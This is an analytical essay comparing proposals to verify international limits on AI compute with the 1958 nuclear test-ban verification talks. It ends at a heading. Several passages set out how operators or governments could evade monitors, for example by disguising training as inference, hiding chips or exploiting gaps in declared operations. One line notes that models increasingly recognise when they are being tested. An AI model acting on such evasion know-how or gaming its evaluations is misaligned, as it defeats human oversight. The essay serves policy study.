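# Proposing AI verification before the technology works: agenda-setting and premature commitment

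## What it means to propose verification before it works

Verification is how one party to an agreement gains confidence that another is keeping it. Governments that might accept limits on advanced AI are in much the same position as the nuclear powers in the 1950s. None will hold back unless it can check that its rivals are holding back too, and most of the methods for doing so are unfinished. Some scientists want to name the goals and methods of verification now, so that the work gets done. Others think an early proposal can do more harm than none. Both camps can find support in the nuclear test ban talks.

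In July and August 1958, scientists from eight countries, four from each side of the Cold War, met in Geneva to work out how to detect secret nuclear tests. Underground tests were the hardest to detect. *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (Barth 1998) recounts that the experts had measurements from only one underground explosion, Rainier, which the United States had set off in Nevada in September 1957 with a force equal to 1,700 tons of TNT. After 30 sessions, they agreed that "a workable and effective control system" was "technically feasible", and diplomats opened treaty negotiations on 31 October with that report in hand. In January 1959, the American negotiators presented data from newer tests, which they believed showed that the system would perform far worse than the experts had estimated. The system was never built.

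The case for proposing verification early is that the methods take years to develop and somebody has to ask for them first. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a shock on the scale of the Cuban Missile Crisis can push even rival powers to cooperate quickly. Whether governments then have a set of tested methods or only a few half-built ones will depend on earlier funding and pilot projects. Naming verification as a goal also gives funders something to pay for and officials something to ask about.

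Sceptics worry that if a method fails in public, opponents of an agreement can present the failure as proof that nobody could ever verify compliance. They also worry that negotiators may write a method that hasn't failed publicly into a treaty, tying governments to instruments chosen on very little evidence.

These claims are compatible, and in 1958 they were true of the same proposal. Richards and Zavales (1996) conclude in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* that low confidence in seismic monitoring was one reason the 1963 treaty did not ban underground tests. The same perceived failure, and the wish to learn about foreign tests, led the United States and the Soviet Union to start new instrument and research programmes around 1960. Richards and Zavales credit those programmes with turning seismology into a modern quantitative science.

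### Immature mechanisms

A verification mechanism is a specific tool or procedure for verification, such as a seismic network, an inspection or a monitor on a data-centre network. Verification for AI has two parts, which *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) calls completeness and correctness. Completeness means accounting for every chip that could train a model, and correctness means checking that the owners use those chips as declared. A nuclear test ban posed only something like the completeness problem, since nobody declares a forbidden explosion. AI chips mostly do permitted work, so verifiers must check how the chips are used as well as find them.

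A mechanism is immature if nobody has shown that it works at the needed scale against a party trying to cheat. Many mechanisms that look ready are immature by this definition. For example, an outside observer can already detect the high, steady power draw of a large training run, but power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that no published study gives a false-positive rate for this method.

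The clause about cheating makes an even larger difference. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), inspectors could find most undeclared data centres of roughly 10,000 H100s or more (an Nvidia AI chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power) if their owners don't try to hide them. If an owner does try, a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could stay hidden.

A mechanism can also be immature without being new. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, and Baker and colleagues rate them as ready to implement, yet their effect depends on how many accomplices a violator has and how loyal they are. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) grant that many of the ideal tools are not yet feasible but argue that access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often take their place. If a government lets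 inspectors in, cruder instruments can be enough, so how mature a mechanism has to be depends partly on what each side will tolerate on its territory.

Seismic monitoring in 1958 was immature by this standard. The experts could draw on only one nuclear test, and the kind of network they recommended did not exist. Edward Teller, the physicist who led the scientific opposition to a test ban, complained that the experts had not discussed deliberate evasion.

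### Three kinds of proposal

A scientist who proposes verification may be stating a goal, setting a performance standard or specifying a design. These carry different risks, and much of the disagreement over early proposals comes from treating them as the same thing.

A *goal statement* says what should be checkable and leaves the method open. At disarmament talks in London in 1957, American negotiators said that any nuclear test ban had to come with a control system adequate to prevent secret tests, and that scientists from East and West could work out the details. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* reports that a group of Chinese and Western scientists who met in Venice in September 2024 called for techniques that would let states rigorously verify AI safety claims. The group left the choice of technique for later, and suggested in IDAIS's *Consensus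 Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that an international body could, over time, set standards for verification methods.

Campaigners have since made such requests more urgent but not much more specific. The Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement (AI that improves itself) and to start negotiating now on international thresholds and an authority able to verify them.

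A goal statement contains no number, so new data can hardly refute it. But it may set a standard that no method can meet, and so become a reason to put off an agreement. In 1958 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, at first rejected the technical talks because he suspected they were a deliberate delay.

A *performance requirement* says how well a system must detect violations, by whatever method. The Geneva experts settled on a system that would identify at least 90 percent of seismic events equivalent to an explosion of five kilotons or more. Herbert Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, which the CIA later declassified, describes how they reached that requirement. The Soviet side had insisted on planning for explosions as small as one kiloton. To do this, the Western team's first design needed about 650 stations worldwide, compared with 100 in the Soviet proposal. The Western delegates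 then suggested aiming for good identification at five kilotons, which by their criteria reduced the number of stations needed to 160 to 170, about a quarter of the number in their first design.

Figures like these are probabilities, although people tend to quote them as fixed limits. Corden, in a 2013 review of the comprehensive test ban, objects to the term detection "threshold" because it implies that nobody could detect a smaller explosion. He prefers the approach of a National Research Council committee, which calculated what networks would detect with 90 percent and with 10 percent probability. Even a 10 percent chance of detection is a risk for a country considering a secret test.

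AI verification has no performance requirement this exact. Baker and colleagues come closest, with a study that covers the use of thousands of AI chips for several months and methods that could work even against a state determined to conceal a violation. A negotiator could take the size of the violation and the type of opponent from that scope, but not the share of violations to be caught or the number of false alarms governments would accept. Discredit is the worry that best fits a performance requirement, because the requirement gives critics a number, and one new set of measurements may be enough to show that the proposed system falls short of it.

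A *design commitment* fixes the instruments, numbers or procedures. The Geneva experts made this kind of commitment too, by proposing 160 to 170 land posts and about ten ships, with written specifications for the equipment. The posts were to be as little as 1,000 kilometres apart in earthquake regions and about 1,700 kilometres apart in quieter parts of the continents, with about 30 specialists at each.

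For AI, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) is comparably detailed. It describes a way to fingerprint all data entering and leaving a computing cluster, so that the operator can prove to an auditor that it ran no undeclared workloads. A conference paper binds nobody, but the design would become a commitment if a dialogue or a draft treaty named it as the verification method. The main worry is lock-in, because once governments have negotiated the number of posts or the type of sensor, any revision reopens the negotiation.

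The Geneva report tied a performance figure to a design, so doubts about the figure became doubts about the whole network. This is a reason to judge goals, performance figures and designs separately in AI proposals. Objections to naming a particular sensor in 2026 may not apply to naming a goal.

### Unofficial dialogues

Governments picked the delegations to the official Geneva conference, and the Soviet one included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin. Many AI proposals come instead from unofficial dialogues, which diplomats call "Track II", where scientists or former officials from rival states meet without speaking for their governments.

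Private scientists can suggest ideas that a government cannot yet propose, because an official proposal is also an offer in the negotiation. The Soviet Union regarded inspection on its territory as a cover for espionage. If it had been the first to suggest foreign-supervised instruments there, it would have given up part of that position before getting anything in return. A private scientist who suggests them concedes nothing, and the government can see how the other side reacts before it adopts the idea or ignores it.

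Something like this happened in 1962 at a London meeting of the Pugwash Conferences, which brought together scientists from both blocs. Three American and three Soviet participants suggested sealed, automatic seismic stations, soon nicknamed black boxes. According to Richards and Zavales, the Soviet government said it would consider the idea, formally proposed it in November and then named three possible sites. American officials thought that as few as seven stations might be enough, but the Soviets would not accept more than three, and the private talks between the two governments ended on 31 January 1963. The scientists' idea had reached government negotiations within months, but it did not close the gap between the two sides.

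The nearest AI equivalent is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), the series that included the Venice meeting. It began near Oxford in 2023 and has since met in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists presented a list of red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm" according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. That is the organisers' own description, and officials can express enthusiasm in a meeting without committing to anything. The distinction between official and unofficial is also unclear in practice, since the signatories in Venice included the executive director of Singapore's AI Safety Institute.

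Other channels include a Track II dialogue on AI and national security, in which R. David Edelman, featured in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), has taken part for seven years. In November 2026, Shih, Song and colleagues published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, joint work by American, Chinese and other researchers on turning governance goals into concrete claims that can be checked. They say the verification mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing. Official talks are well behind. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026 without reaching a formal AI agreement, and Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, could point only to an American plan for an incident line.

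### Seismic signals and the test-ban talks

When an underground explosion releases no radioactive debris, seismic waves are the only sign of it at a distance. The fastest of these, the P-wave, travels through the Earth's deep interior much as sound travels through air. A seismologist can use its arrival times at several stations to estimate where it started.

Magnitude is the size of the signal on a logarithmic scale, so that one unit means a tenfold difference in amplitude. Yield is the energy of the explosion in kilotons of TNT. Weapons designers care about yield, seismographs record magnitude, and the conversion between them depends on the rock around the shot and along the path of the waves. American estimates in 1959 apparently used

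m = 3.9 + (2/3) log Y

where m is the magnitude and Y the yield. For what became the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, Richards and Zavales give a relation that seismologists published in 1992:

m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

A five-kiloton underground nuclear test has a seismic magnitude of about 4.4 on the 1959 formula. In Kazakhstan the magnitude would be about 5.0, a signal four times as large. Nobody at Geneva could have measured the difference, because the Soviet Union did not conduct its first underground test until October 1961.

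Detection is noticing a seismic event, and identification is telling whether it was an earthquake or an explosion. Earthquakes make both harder, since about ten a day worldwide produce waves comparable to Rainier's. An instrument in Alaska, 3,700 kilometres from the shot, picked up Rainier, but its record for the same 24 hours contains numerous other signals of similar size. Smaller explosions are harder to pick out because earthquakes of similar size are more common. American researchers' revised estimates from 1962 gave the Soviet Union about 40 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75 and about 170 above magnitude 4.0.

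The experts of 1958 accepted only one way of telling explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes outward in all directions, so the ground should first move upward at every distant station, whereas in an earthquake it should first move downward at some of them. The method needed a clear reading at five stations, and noise often hides the first movement. A much better test compares P-waves with the slower waves that spread along the surface, which earthquakes produce far more strongly than explosions do. Seismologists worked it out too late to affect the talks of 1958 to 1963.

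According to Scoville, the Geneva design would detect one-kiloton underground explosions but distinguish only a small percentage of them from earthquakes. Even among events equivalent to five kilotons or more, it would leave 20 to 100 a year unidentified, and those would need on-site inspection. Each unidentified event could therefore lead to a demand to send foreign inspectors into a country's territory, so the identification rate became a matter for heads of government.

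The test-ban talks ran, with long gaps, for almost four decades. Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, first proposed a halt to nuclear testing in 1954. The Conference of Experts met from 1 July to 21 August 1958, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began formal negotiations that October. In 1963 the three signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which bans tests in the atmosphere, space and the oceans. Over the next thirty years the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 tests underground. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped underground tests at 150 kilotons. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear test explosions of any size, followed in September 1996. The United States was the first country to sign it, but the US Senate voted against ratifying it in 1999.

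## How far AI verification has come

In 2021 there were few practical proposals for verifying agreements on AI. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, offered some to start the discussion, including inspections to check whether AI could control a military drone's weapons. Attention has since moved to the data centres where companies train and run large models. Researchers have designed many verification mechanisms for these centres, and by the summer of 2026 two companies were working on pilots.

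The mechanisms are easier to compare when applied to the same claim. Suppose a government declares, under a future treaty, that nobody on its territory has carried out an undeclared training run (the long computation that produces a model) of more than 10²⁶ operations. That number is a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which a rule applies. Any such threshold will become outdated as training methods improve, but a specific number makes it possible to work out what a monitor would have to detect.

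### The size of a forbidden run

The number of chips a run needs, multiplied by the number of days it takes, is

chips × days = C / (s × u × 86,400)

where C is the total number of operations, s is the top speed of one chip in operations per second, u is utilisation (the share of that speed the chip reaches in practice) and 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. Assume a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly that of an H100, and a utilisation of 40 percent. The run then takes about 2.9 million chip-days. That could mean 96,000 chips for a month, 29,000 for 100 days or 7,900 for a year. Newer chips are faster, and at two and a half times the speed about 11,600 could finish in 100 days. If each H100 draws 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, which is also an assumption, 29,000 of them need about 43 megawatts.

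That is a big installation, but a determined owner could hide one that size, according to the estimates in *How to Catch a GPU*. The owner could also split the work across several sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could train one model together, and six would be enough here.

Hiding the run on declared chips may be even easier. A country with a million H100s has 365 million chip-days a year, and the forbidden run would use 0.8 percent of them, so a verifier could account for 99 percent of the country's AI computing and still not rule it out.

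### Finding the chips

The simplest check is to count chips. As Scher and Thiergart describe it, each country declares the data centres that house AI chips, and the owners enter every chip and its location in a central registry. Inspectors visit, check a random sample of chip identifiers against the registry, and install cameras to watch for anyone removing or swapping hardware. Tracking of new chips could start at the factory, because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones. Inspectors could skip sites with too little hardware to matter, but few sites will fall into that group if small ones can train a model together.

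All this depends on a complete first count. Millions of AI chips already existed in 2024, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of them. A government that held back 29,000 chips at the start could pass every later inspection of its declared sites. The missing chips would be hard to find because from a distance they look like any other computers.

Inspectors could use satellite images and power records to find undeclared sites. Analysts would look for new buildings with large electricity supplies and cooling equipment, then ask for a visit or pass the lead to an intelligence agency. But satellite images are unlikely to show whether a data centre contains AI chips, and analysts may not even be able to tell it from other industrial buildings. Scher and Thiergart think a search for hidden data centres could work if an agreement only had to cover very large ones, such as those with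 more than 50,000 chips. The 100-day run needs little more than half that many. Scher and Thiergart would rather rely on tracking the chips.

### Checking what declared chips do

Even after inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to tell training from inference, which means running a finished model. Sensors outside the chips can measure power draw and network traffic, which often differ between the two activities. However, an operator could disguise training as inference by slowing it by perhaps 20 percent, a delay that a government could easily accept.

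Scher and Thiergart suggest a way to make this harder. An inspector would read the code while the chips did permitted work and record their power use and traffic. The sensors would then only have to compare new readings with the recorded ones, and the inspector would check the code again if the two diverged. This assumes that the operator's work changes little from month to month and that the inspector saw the code that was actually running.

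Inspectors could check limits on the connections between chips without reading any code. Thousands of chips training one model must constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas a few dozen or a few hundred can run a finished model by themselves. Inspectors could therefore have a data centre divided into groups of, say, 128 chips, with links between the groups that are fast enough for text but far too slow for joint training. They would use cameras and visits to confirm that nobody had rewired the links. However, slow links might also block permitted work with images and video, and researchers may find ways to train models with much less communication.

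#### Network taps and repeated computation

A more ambitious approach is to record what the chips send and receive, then repeat a sample of the work to see whether the operator described it truthfully. The fullest plan comes from Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for an international halt to the most advanced AI development. It relies on hashes, which are short codes computed from data. Anyone who changes the data will get a different hash, but nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data. The plan has five steps:

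1. A tap on the network cable copies everything that enters or leaves a group of chips and computes hashes of it.
2. The tap sends the hashes to the verifier, while the operator keeps the data.
3. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random, and the operator has to feed the matching data into a sealed set of computers inside its own facility.
4. These computers come from at least three separate supply chains, so that the operator, the verifier and a third party each have one they trust. Each repeats the declared computation and checks that it produces the recorded output.
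5. If the computers agree, they release a verdict and nothing else.

An operator who cannot produce data that matches a hash has failed the test outright. The amount of checking is also manageable. If a share p of the work is falsely described, the chance that n random checks will catch at least one false description is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In the country with a million chips, the share of work that is falsely described (p) is 0.8 percent, so about 380 checks give a 95 percent chance of catching the forbidden run. The number of checks needed depends on this share, not on the number of chips. But the formula assumes that a check always exposes a false description, and it covers only work on chips that have taps.

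Repeating a computation exactly is hard because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them. Cankaya's solution is to have the operator log the details that affect rounding, such as how many requests the chips processed together, and a proof-of-concept program has reproduced the results of a model with four billion parameters. For inference, taps can surround a few hundred chips at a time, but for training they may have to surround the whole cluster or handle much heavier traffic inside it.

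An operator might also smuggle data past the taps by radio, through the power lines or in the timing of network messages. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* specifies a gateway that would remove hidden signals from the tapped cables. A demonstration device should cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

Many parts of the verification system Cankaya proposes are already on the market. For example, Deutsche Börse, which operates the Frankfurt stock exchange, has used 60 devices to copy and time-stamp its network traffic. But nobody has built the whole system, and Cankaya presents the plan as a draft for others to criticise.

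#### A jointly trusted data centre

The repeated computations could also run in a separate building that both governments have inspected. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, combines a "mutually verified data center" of this kind with special-purpose verification hardware in each country's own data centres.

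The operator would keep a transcript of the training run, including the data, the settings and copies of the model saved at intervals. The verifier would choose an interval to check. The shared data centre would repeat the training from the saved copy at the start of that interval and report only whether the result matched the next saved copy. This would need far less computing power than the original run because only short segments are repeated.

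Both governments would have to believe that no information leaked from the building. Scher and Thiergart expect that in some situations where states would want such checks, a country's models and code could be as secret as the location of its nuclear weapons.

The operations declared for each run must also add up to the total the chips performed, and operators can exploit any gap. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run declared at 10²⁵ operations may have used 1.5 × 10²⁵. An operator could falsely claim to have repeated calculations and use the spare capacity for something else. Twenty such runs would leave 10²⁶ operations unexplained.

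#### Attestation by the chips

An attestation is a cryptographically signed report from a chip or machine about its identity or what it has run. Each chip signs its reports with a secret key it holds. If chips signed records of their work, a regulator could add up the records to see whether any run had passed 10²⁶ operations.

A server could also check roughly where a chip is by sending it a message and timing the signed reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within a millisecond can be no more than 150 kilometres away. Location checks are already politically disputed, however.

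The chip's key must stay secret, because anyone who extracts it can make another device pass for the chip. H100s have such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could protect it from a government with physical access. One remedy is to seal the chip in a box with a second, simpler processor that does the monitoring. The box would destroy the chip if anyone opened it, and engineers could add such boxes to chips already in use.

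Cankaya thinks researchers should largely give up trying to make advanced chips that two rival states can both trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding any parts that an inspector could see. Nuclear arms control specialists have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides trust, and they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The tap design therefore uses several computers that check one another. Its only shared parts are components such as glass fibre splitters, which an inspector can examine under a microscope.

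### Whistleblowers and interviews

Somebody who works at a secret data centre might reveal it, which technical checks on declared chips will not do. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) proposes secure, anonymous channels for reporting secret projects, rewards for whistleblowers, and asylum for them and their families. One model for the rewards is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors could also question researchers and officials. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives its inspectors a similar right at chemical plants. Lie detectors would add little, because scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening.

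The number of people to watch is fairly small. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers have the skills to advance frontier AI. But if AI systems take over most of the research, a secret project will need fewer people and so have fewer potential whistleblowers.

### The first pilots

Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, and Lucid Computing, a startup, are trying to turn some of these ideas into working systems. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (about the end of July 2026) describes a pilot that combines network taps and repeated computation on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The pilot uses DiFR, which checks a model's outputs by running the model again and allows for small rounding differences. Amodo is also working on power analysis and on memory wipes, which fill a machine's memory with random data to show that nothing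 else is stored there.

Lucid Computing is concentrating on attacks against verification systems. Its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* sets out an 18-month project on two servers, with eight H100s each, at a government-funded research institute. The system has to check claims about where the chips are, how the operator is using them and which model they have loaded. A separate circuit board starts before the server, checks its software and signs the power readings. The processors attest to the model, a network card limits and records traffic, and another machine compares all this with the operator's description of the job.

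The institute will then try to break the system. Its red team, which plays the attackers, will write its own test plan without showing it to Lucid. The team will try to fake attestations and power readings, hide network traffic and tamper with the hardware. Lucid has agreed to publish the results even if the system fails. The targets include detecting any unauthorised change in the chips' location and estimating the amount of computation from power use to within 10 percent.

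An error of 10 percent in power readings might be acceptable for a single site. A data centre with 100,000 H100s can do about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, so that error leaves room for only about a third of the forbidden run. Across a million chips over a year, it would leave room for twelve such runs. In a large country, such readings could support other checks but could not replace them.

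Neither company appears to have published results from its pilot yet. It is unclear how far Lucid had got by the summer, because Amodo described the testbed as already operating, while Lucid's own account reads like the announcement of a project just starting. Lucid also offers other researchers free use of one cabinet at a data centre in Sunnyvale, California, if they commit to publishing their findings. The cabinet may or may not get AI chips, according to Lucid Computing's *AI Infrastructure Field Guide*.

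These systems are very small. On the assumptions used above, Lucid's 16 chips would need almost 500 years to complete the forbidden run. Lucid Computing says that its system is "not a treaty-grade verification stack" and cannot detect undeclared chips, and that nobody has worked out how to scale from two servers to 100,000 chips. It also cites Amodo's assessment that the algorithms for repeating computations have advanced a good deal, but that the security of the computers that would run them, the installation of taps and the physical security of sites are all "not on track". According to Amodo, attacks on recomputation systems had not begun.

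### How ready the mechanisms are

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of dozens of mechanisms and estimated how much research time each would need. The table lists some of their estimates alongside the furthest stage each mechanism seems to have reached by the end of 2026.

| Mechanism | Estimate in 2024 | Stage at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and inspections | High feasibility, under 1 year | On paper for AI; nuclear treaties use similar inspections |
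| Satellite observation | High, under 1 year | Deployed for other purposes |
| Recorded patterns of power and traffic | High, under 2 years | Laboratory demonstration; power readings in a pilot |
| Slow links between groups of chips | High, under 1 year | On paper |
| Repeating sampled work | Medium, 1 to 5 years | Laboratory demonstration; pilot with network taps in progress |
| Jointly trusted data centre | Included in the estimate for repeating work | On paper |
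| Location attestation | High, 2 to 4 years | Small pilot |
| Secure processor beside each chip | Medium, 2 to 5 years | On paper |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | "Likely to be effective" | Deployed in other fields |

A high rating means that a mechanism is practical to set up, not that it would catch a cheat. Satellites get a high rating even though their images rarely show what a data centre is for. The time estimates assume strong political support. More than two years have passed, so governments could by now have had every mechanism in the table with an estimate of under a year, but they have lacked an agreement that calls for them. More research matters most for methods of checking how declared chips are used without exposing an operator's secrets.

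Scher and Thiergart conclude that states could probably verify many agreements even if they had to do so very soon. Harack and colleagues sound less confident about the present, judging that rules on computation in data centres, which would include the 10²⁶ limit, are not verifiable today but would be after five years of serious effort. They consider agreements to pool resources already verifiable, but think detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons would remain difficult to verify even after those five years.

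The two reports differ mainly in how much access they expect governments to grant. Scher and Thiergart imagine leaders frightened enough to let foreign inspectors into data centres and, if necessary, to let them read code. Harack and colleagues deliberately make four pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers can train a model across many small sites with little loss of efficiency.
- Better algorithms may rapidly increase what a given amount of computing can achieve.
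- Armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
- Treaties may have to cover even that secret work.

Their proposals are meant to work even if all four conditions hold. In that case, inspectors cannot simply read the code, so verification has to wait for hardware that protects secrets.

### What is hardest to verify

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. Registries, taps and attestation all work only on chips that inspectors know about, so intelligence agencies and whistleblowers have to find the rest.

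Tampering by a government is almost as serious a problem. Scher and Thiergart assume that a state might spend billions of dollars on defeating the checks, and Baker and colleagues expect that it could get around both chip-based and external monitoring until research has advanced substantially. Verifiers have one advantage, which is that anyone cheating in secret has to get past every check every time. But a government can practise on a copy of the monitoring system until it finds an attack that works.

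Even a successful detection may be ambiguous, because a mismatch between a repeated computation and the record could come from cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory. Cankaya points out that cheats will be bolder if they can blame a mismatch on a malfunction, but that an agreement will soon collapse if governments treat every malfunction as cheating. The Geneva experts faced the same problem with seismic events that they could detect but not identify. For AI, governments would need to agree in advance how to investigate a mismatch, and nobody yet knows how often false alarms would occur.

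Restrictions on research would be harder to verify than the limit on training because research leaves much less to detect. An agreement might need them because better algorithms could eventually let developers train a dangerous model with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Scher cites an analysis of the algorithmic advances behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, or around 10²¹ operations. That is one hundred-thousandth of the training limit, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Researchers can confirm some advances only in larger experiments, which would be easier to notice.

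Scher lists 28 mechanisms that might help. Eight are aimed at secret projects, including whistleblowing, search warrants and sting operations. Twelve would apply to organisations that declare themselves, such as resident auditors and AI systems that screen research code. Five would check how declared chips are used, and three would keep advanced models and methods from spreading. Scher says five of the 28 are not verification in the usual sense. Researcher education, for instance, may discourage violations but doesn't detect them.

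One of the more promising ideas is to inspect the code of every large training run for methods that nobody has published or declared. People working in secret could make a discovery on a few chips, but they would probably need a large, monitored cluster to exploit it fully, and inspectors might catch them there. Such inspections would not stop a government that had also hidden a large cluster.

Inspectors could also test finished models. A sudden improvement that a country's declared training and research couldn't explain would be a reason to look for a hidden project, but the tests are not good enough to settle whether one exists. MIRI's *Summary* of the Scher and Thiergart report, from March 2026, says that AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. Models are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested, and researchers cannot yet put an upper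 limit on what a model can do. A test can show that a model has an ability, but a poor result does not prove that the model lacks it.

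## How early proposals get discredited

Most of the mechanisms proposed for AI have never faced a determined opponent, and some of them will do badly when they do. People who want to keep unfinished methods out of negotiations worry about what happens next. Their argument has four steps:

1. Scientists who propose verification early have little data, so their claims about what it can do are partly guesswork.
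2. Better data arrive and show that some of the claims were wrong.
3. Opponents of the agreement treat the errors as proof that verification cannot work.
4. Governments drop the idea, even if further work would have fixed it.

If this account is right, scientists should not discuss a half-tested method until they have the data. The Geneva system, the network of control posts that experts recommended in August 1958, closely fits the first two steps. Opponents exploited its weaknesses, but many of them had always opposed a test ban. The experts' optimistic figures also turned out to be closer to the truth than the pessimistic ones that replaced them.

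### The network the experts agreed on

Estimates of what a test ban would need varied widely even before the experts met. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) reports that witnesses at Senate hearings early in 1958 called for between ten and 25 monitoring stations on Soviet territory. An American government panel under the physicist Hans Bethe settled on 24, plus mobile inspection teams, and thought this system could detect explosions of one or two kilotons. The panel had no seismologists as members, though it could consult them. Meanwhile the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, announced that the greatest distance at which instruments had detected the Rainier test was 400 kilometres. It raised the figure to 3,700 after scientists protested.

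At Geneva the delegations discussed three designs.

| Design | Control posts on land | What set their spacing | Expected performance underground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet | 100 to 110 | The range of sound waves from explosions in the air | By Western estimates, would identify 5 percent of explosions of 1 kiloton, 50 percent at 5 kilotons and 90 percent at 20 |
| American | About 650 | A clear first movement of the ground at five stations | 90 percent at 1 kiloton |
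| British | 160 to 170, plus about ten ships | The same rule as the American design | 90 percent at 5 kilotons, a small share at 1 kiloton |

The Soviet design relied heavily on existing seismic stations to tell explosions from earthquakes. Western scientists would not depend on stations run by the country under suspicion. Staff at those stations could make the upward jolt of an explosion look like the downward jolt of an earthquake by switching a few wires.

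Two young American physicists, Harold Brown and Richard Latter, calculated the figure of 650 posts. Yevgeny Fedorov, who led the Soviet delegation, made clear that his government would never accept so many. On 5 August William Penney, the head of the British delegation, read out a compromise that the Western scientists had agreed on. It used the American method with a less demanding target of five kilotons, and put 100 to 110 posts on the continents and the rest on islands, each with about ten seismographs. Soviet calculations for the same target gave only 130 posts, according to Scoville, but the Soviet delegation accepted the Western number.

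James Fisk, the American chairman, had suggested a report listing what each of the three designs could and could not do. Fedorov would accept only a report with a single design. Fisk then asked Washington whether the British design was an acceptable risk for the United States, and got no answer. The two sides adopted that design on 11 August anyway. In their closing statement, they called an effective control system feasible "with certain capabilities and limitations", and Jacobson and Stein suspect that most readers skipped the qualification.

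The experts had very little evidence beyond Rainier, yet their agreed conclusions on seismic detection were considerably more optimistic than those the Americans had first presented. In *The Need for Detection*, Bacher (1962), one of the American delegates to the conference, called the knowledge of underground explosions at the time "very fragmentary". The experts also gave little thought to cheating. Bethe presented a paper arguing that nobody could muffle an underground explosion enough to hide it, but other physicists showed within months that he was wrong.

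### The Hardtack II tests

In October 1958 the United States finished Hardtack II, a series of 37 nuclear tests in Nevada, several of them underground. Historians disagree about how many of the underground tests were useful to seismologists. Richards and Zavales count eight, but say only two produced good enough seismic data: Logan, at 5 kilotons, and Blanca, at 19. Jacobson and Stein give the same numbers and add that American scientists used a third explosion, of just 72 tons, to work out how signals grow with yield. Barth counts seven underground explosions, five of them usable.

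With more data than before, the scientists found that they had overestimated Rainier's magnitude. The seven nearby stations that had recorded it also gave unusually high readings for Logan and Blanca. Three other stations at similar distances had not recorded Rainier, and the original analysis had left them out, so the average came only from stations where the signal was strong. Correcting for this lowered the estimate of Rainier's magnitude from 4.25 to 4.06.

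That is a small change. Both figures had a margin of error of 0.4, and the first public paper on Rainier had put its magnitude at 4.6. But as a rule of thumb, the number of earthquakes above a given magnitude grows tenfold each time that magnitude is lowered by one. A drop of 0.19 would therefore mean a little over 50% more earthquakes that an explosion could be mistaken for.

The new records mainly cast doubt on the method of telling explosions from earthquakes. The experts had assumed that a seismologist could read the first movement of the ground if it was twice as strong as the background noise. The new records suggested that it had to be three times as strong, and that first movements were weaker than expected. If a network went from failing to identify one earthquake in ten to failing on nearly all of them, the number of unidentified earthquakes would rise almost tenfold.

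The US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* describes a meeting on 30 December 1958 at which government seismologists told senior officials that the Geneva report's conclusions about five-kiloton explosions actually applied to explosions of about 20 kilotons. In January the American delegation told the Soviets that there would be 200 to 1,000 unidentified earthquakes a year equivalent to five kilotons or more, at least ten times the earlier estimate of 20 to 100. Later that month Carl Romney, a seismologist with the US Air Force, told a Senate subcommittee that the number would probably be 700 to 3,000, with at least 100 of them in the Soviet Union and China.

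The second step of the argument also holds, but the new figures were uncertain too. The scientists who first briefed the diplomats thought the findings fell within experimental error. Fisk told the December meeting that further tests could raise or lower the estimates. Some of President Eisenhower's science advisers later felt they had approved the new magnitude for Rainier too quickly.

### What each side did with the new data

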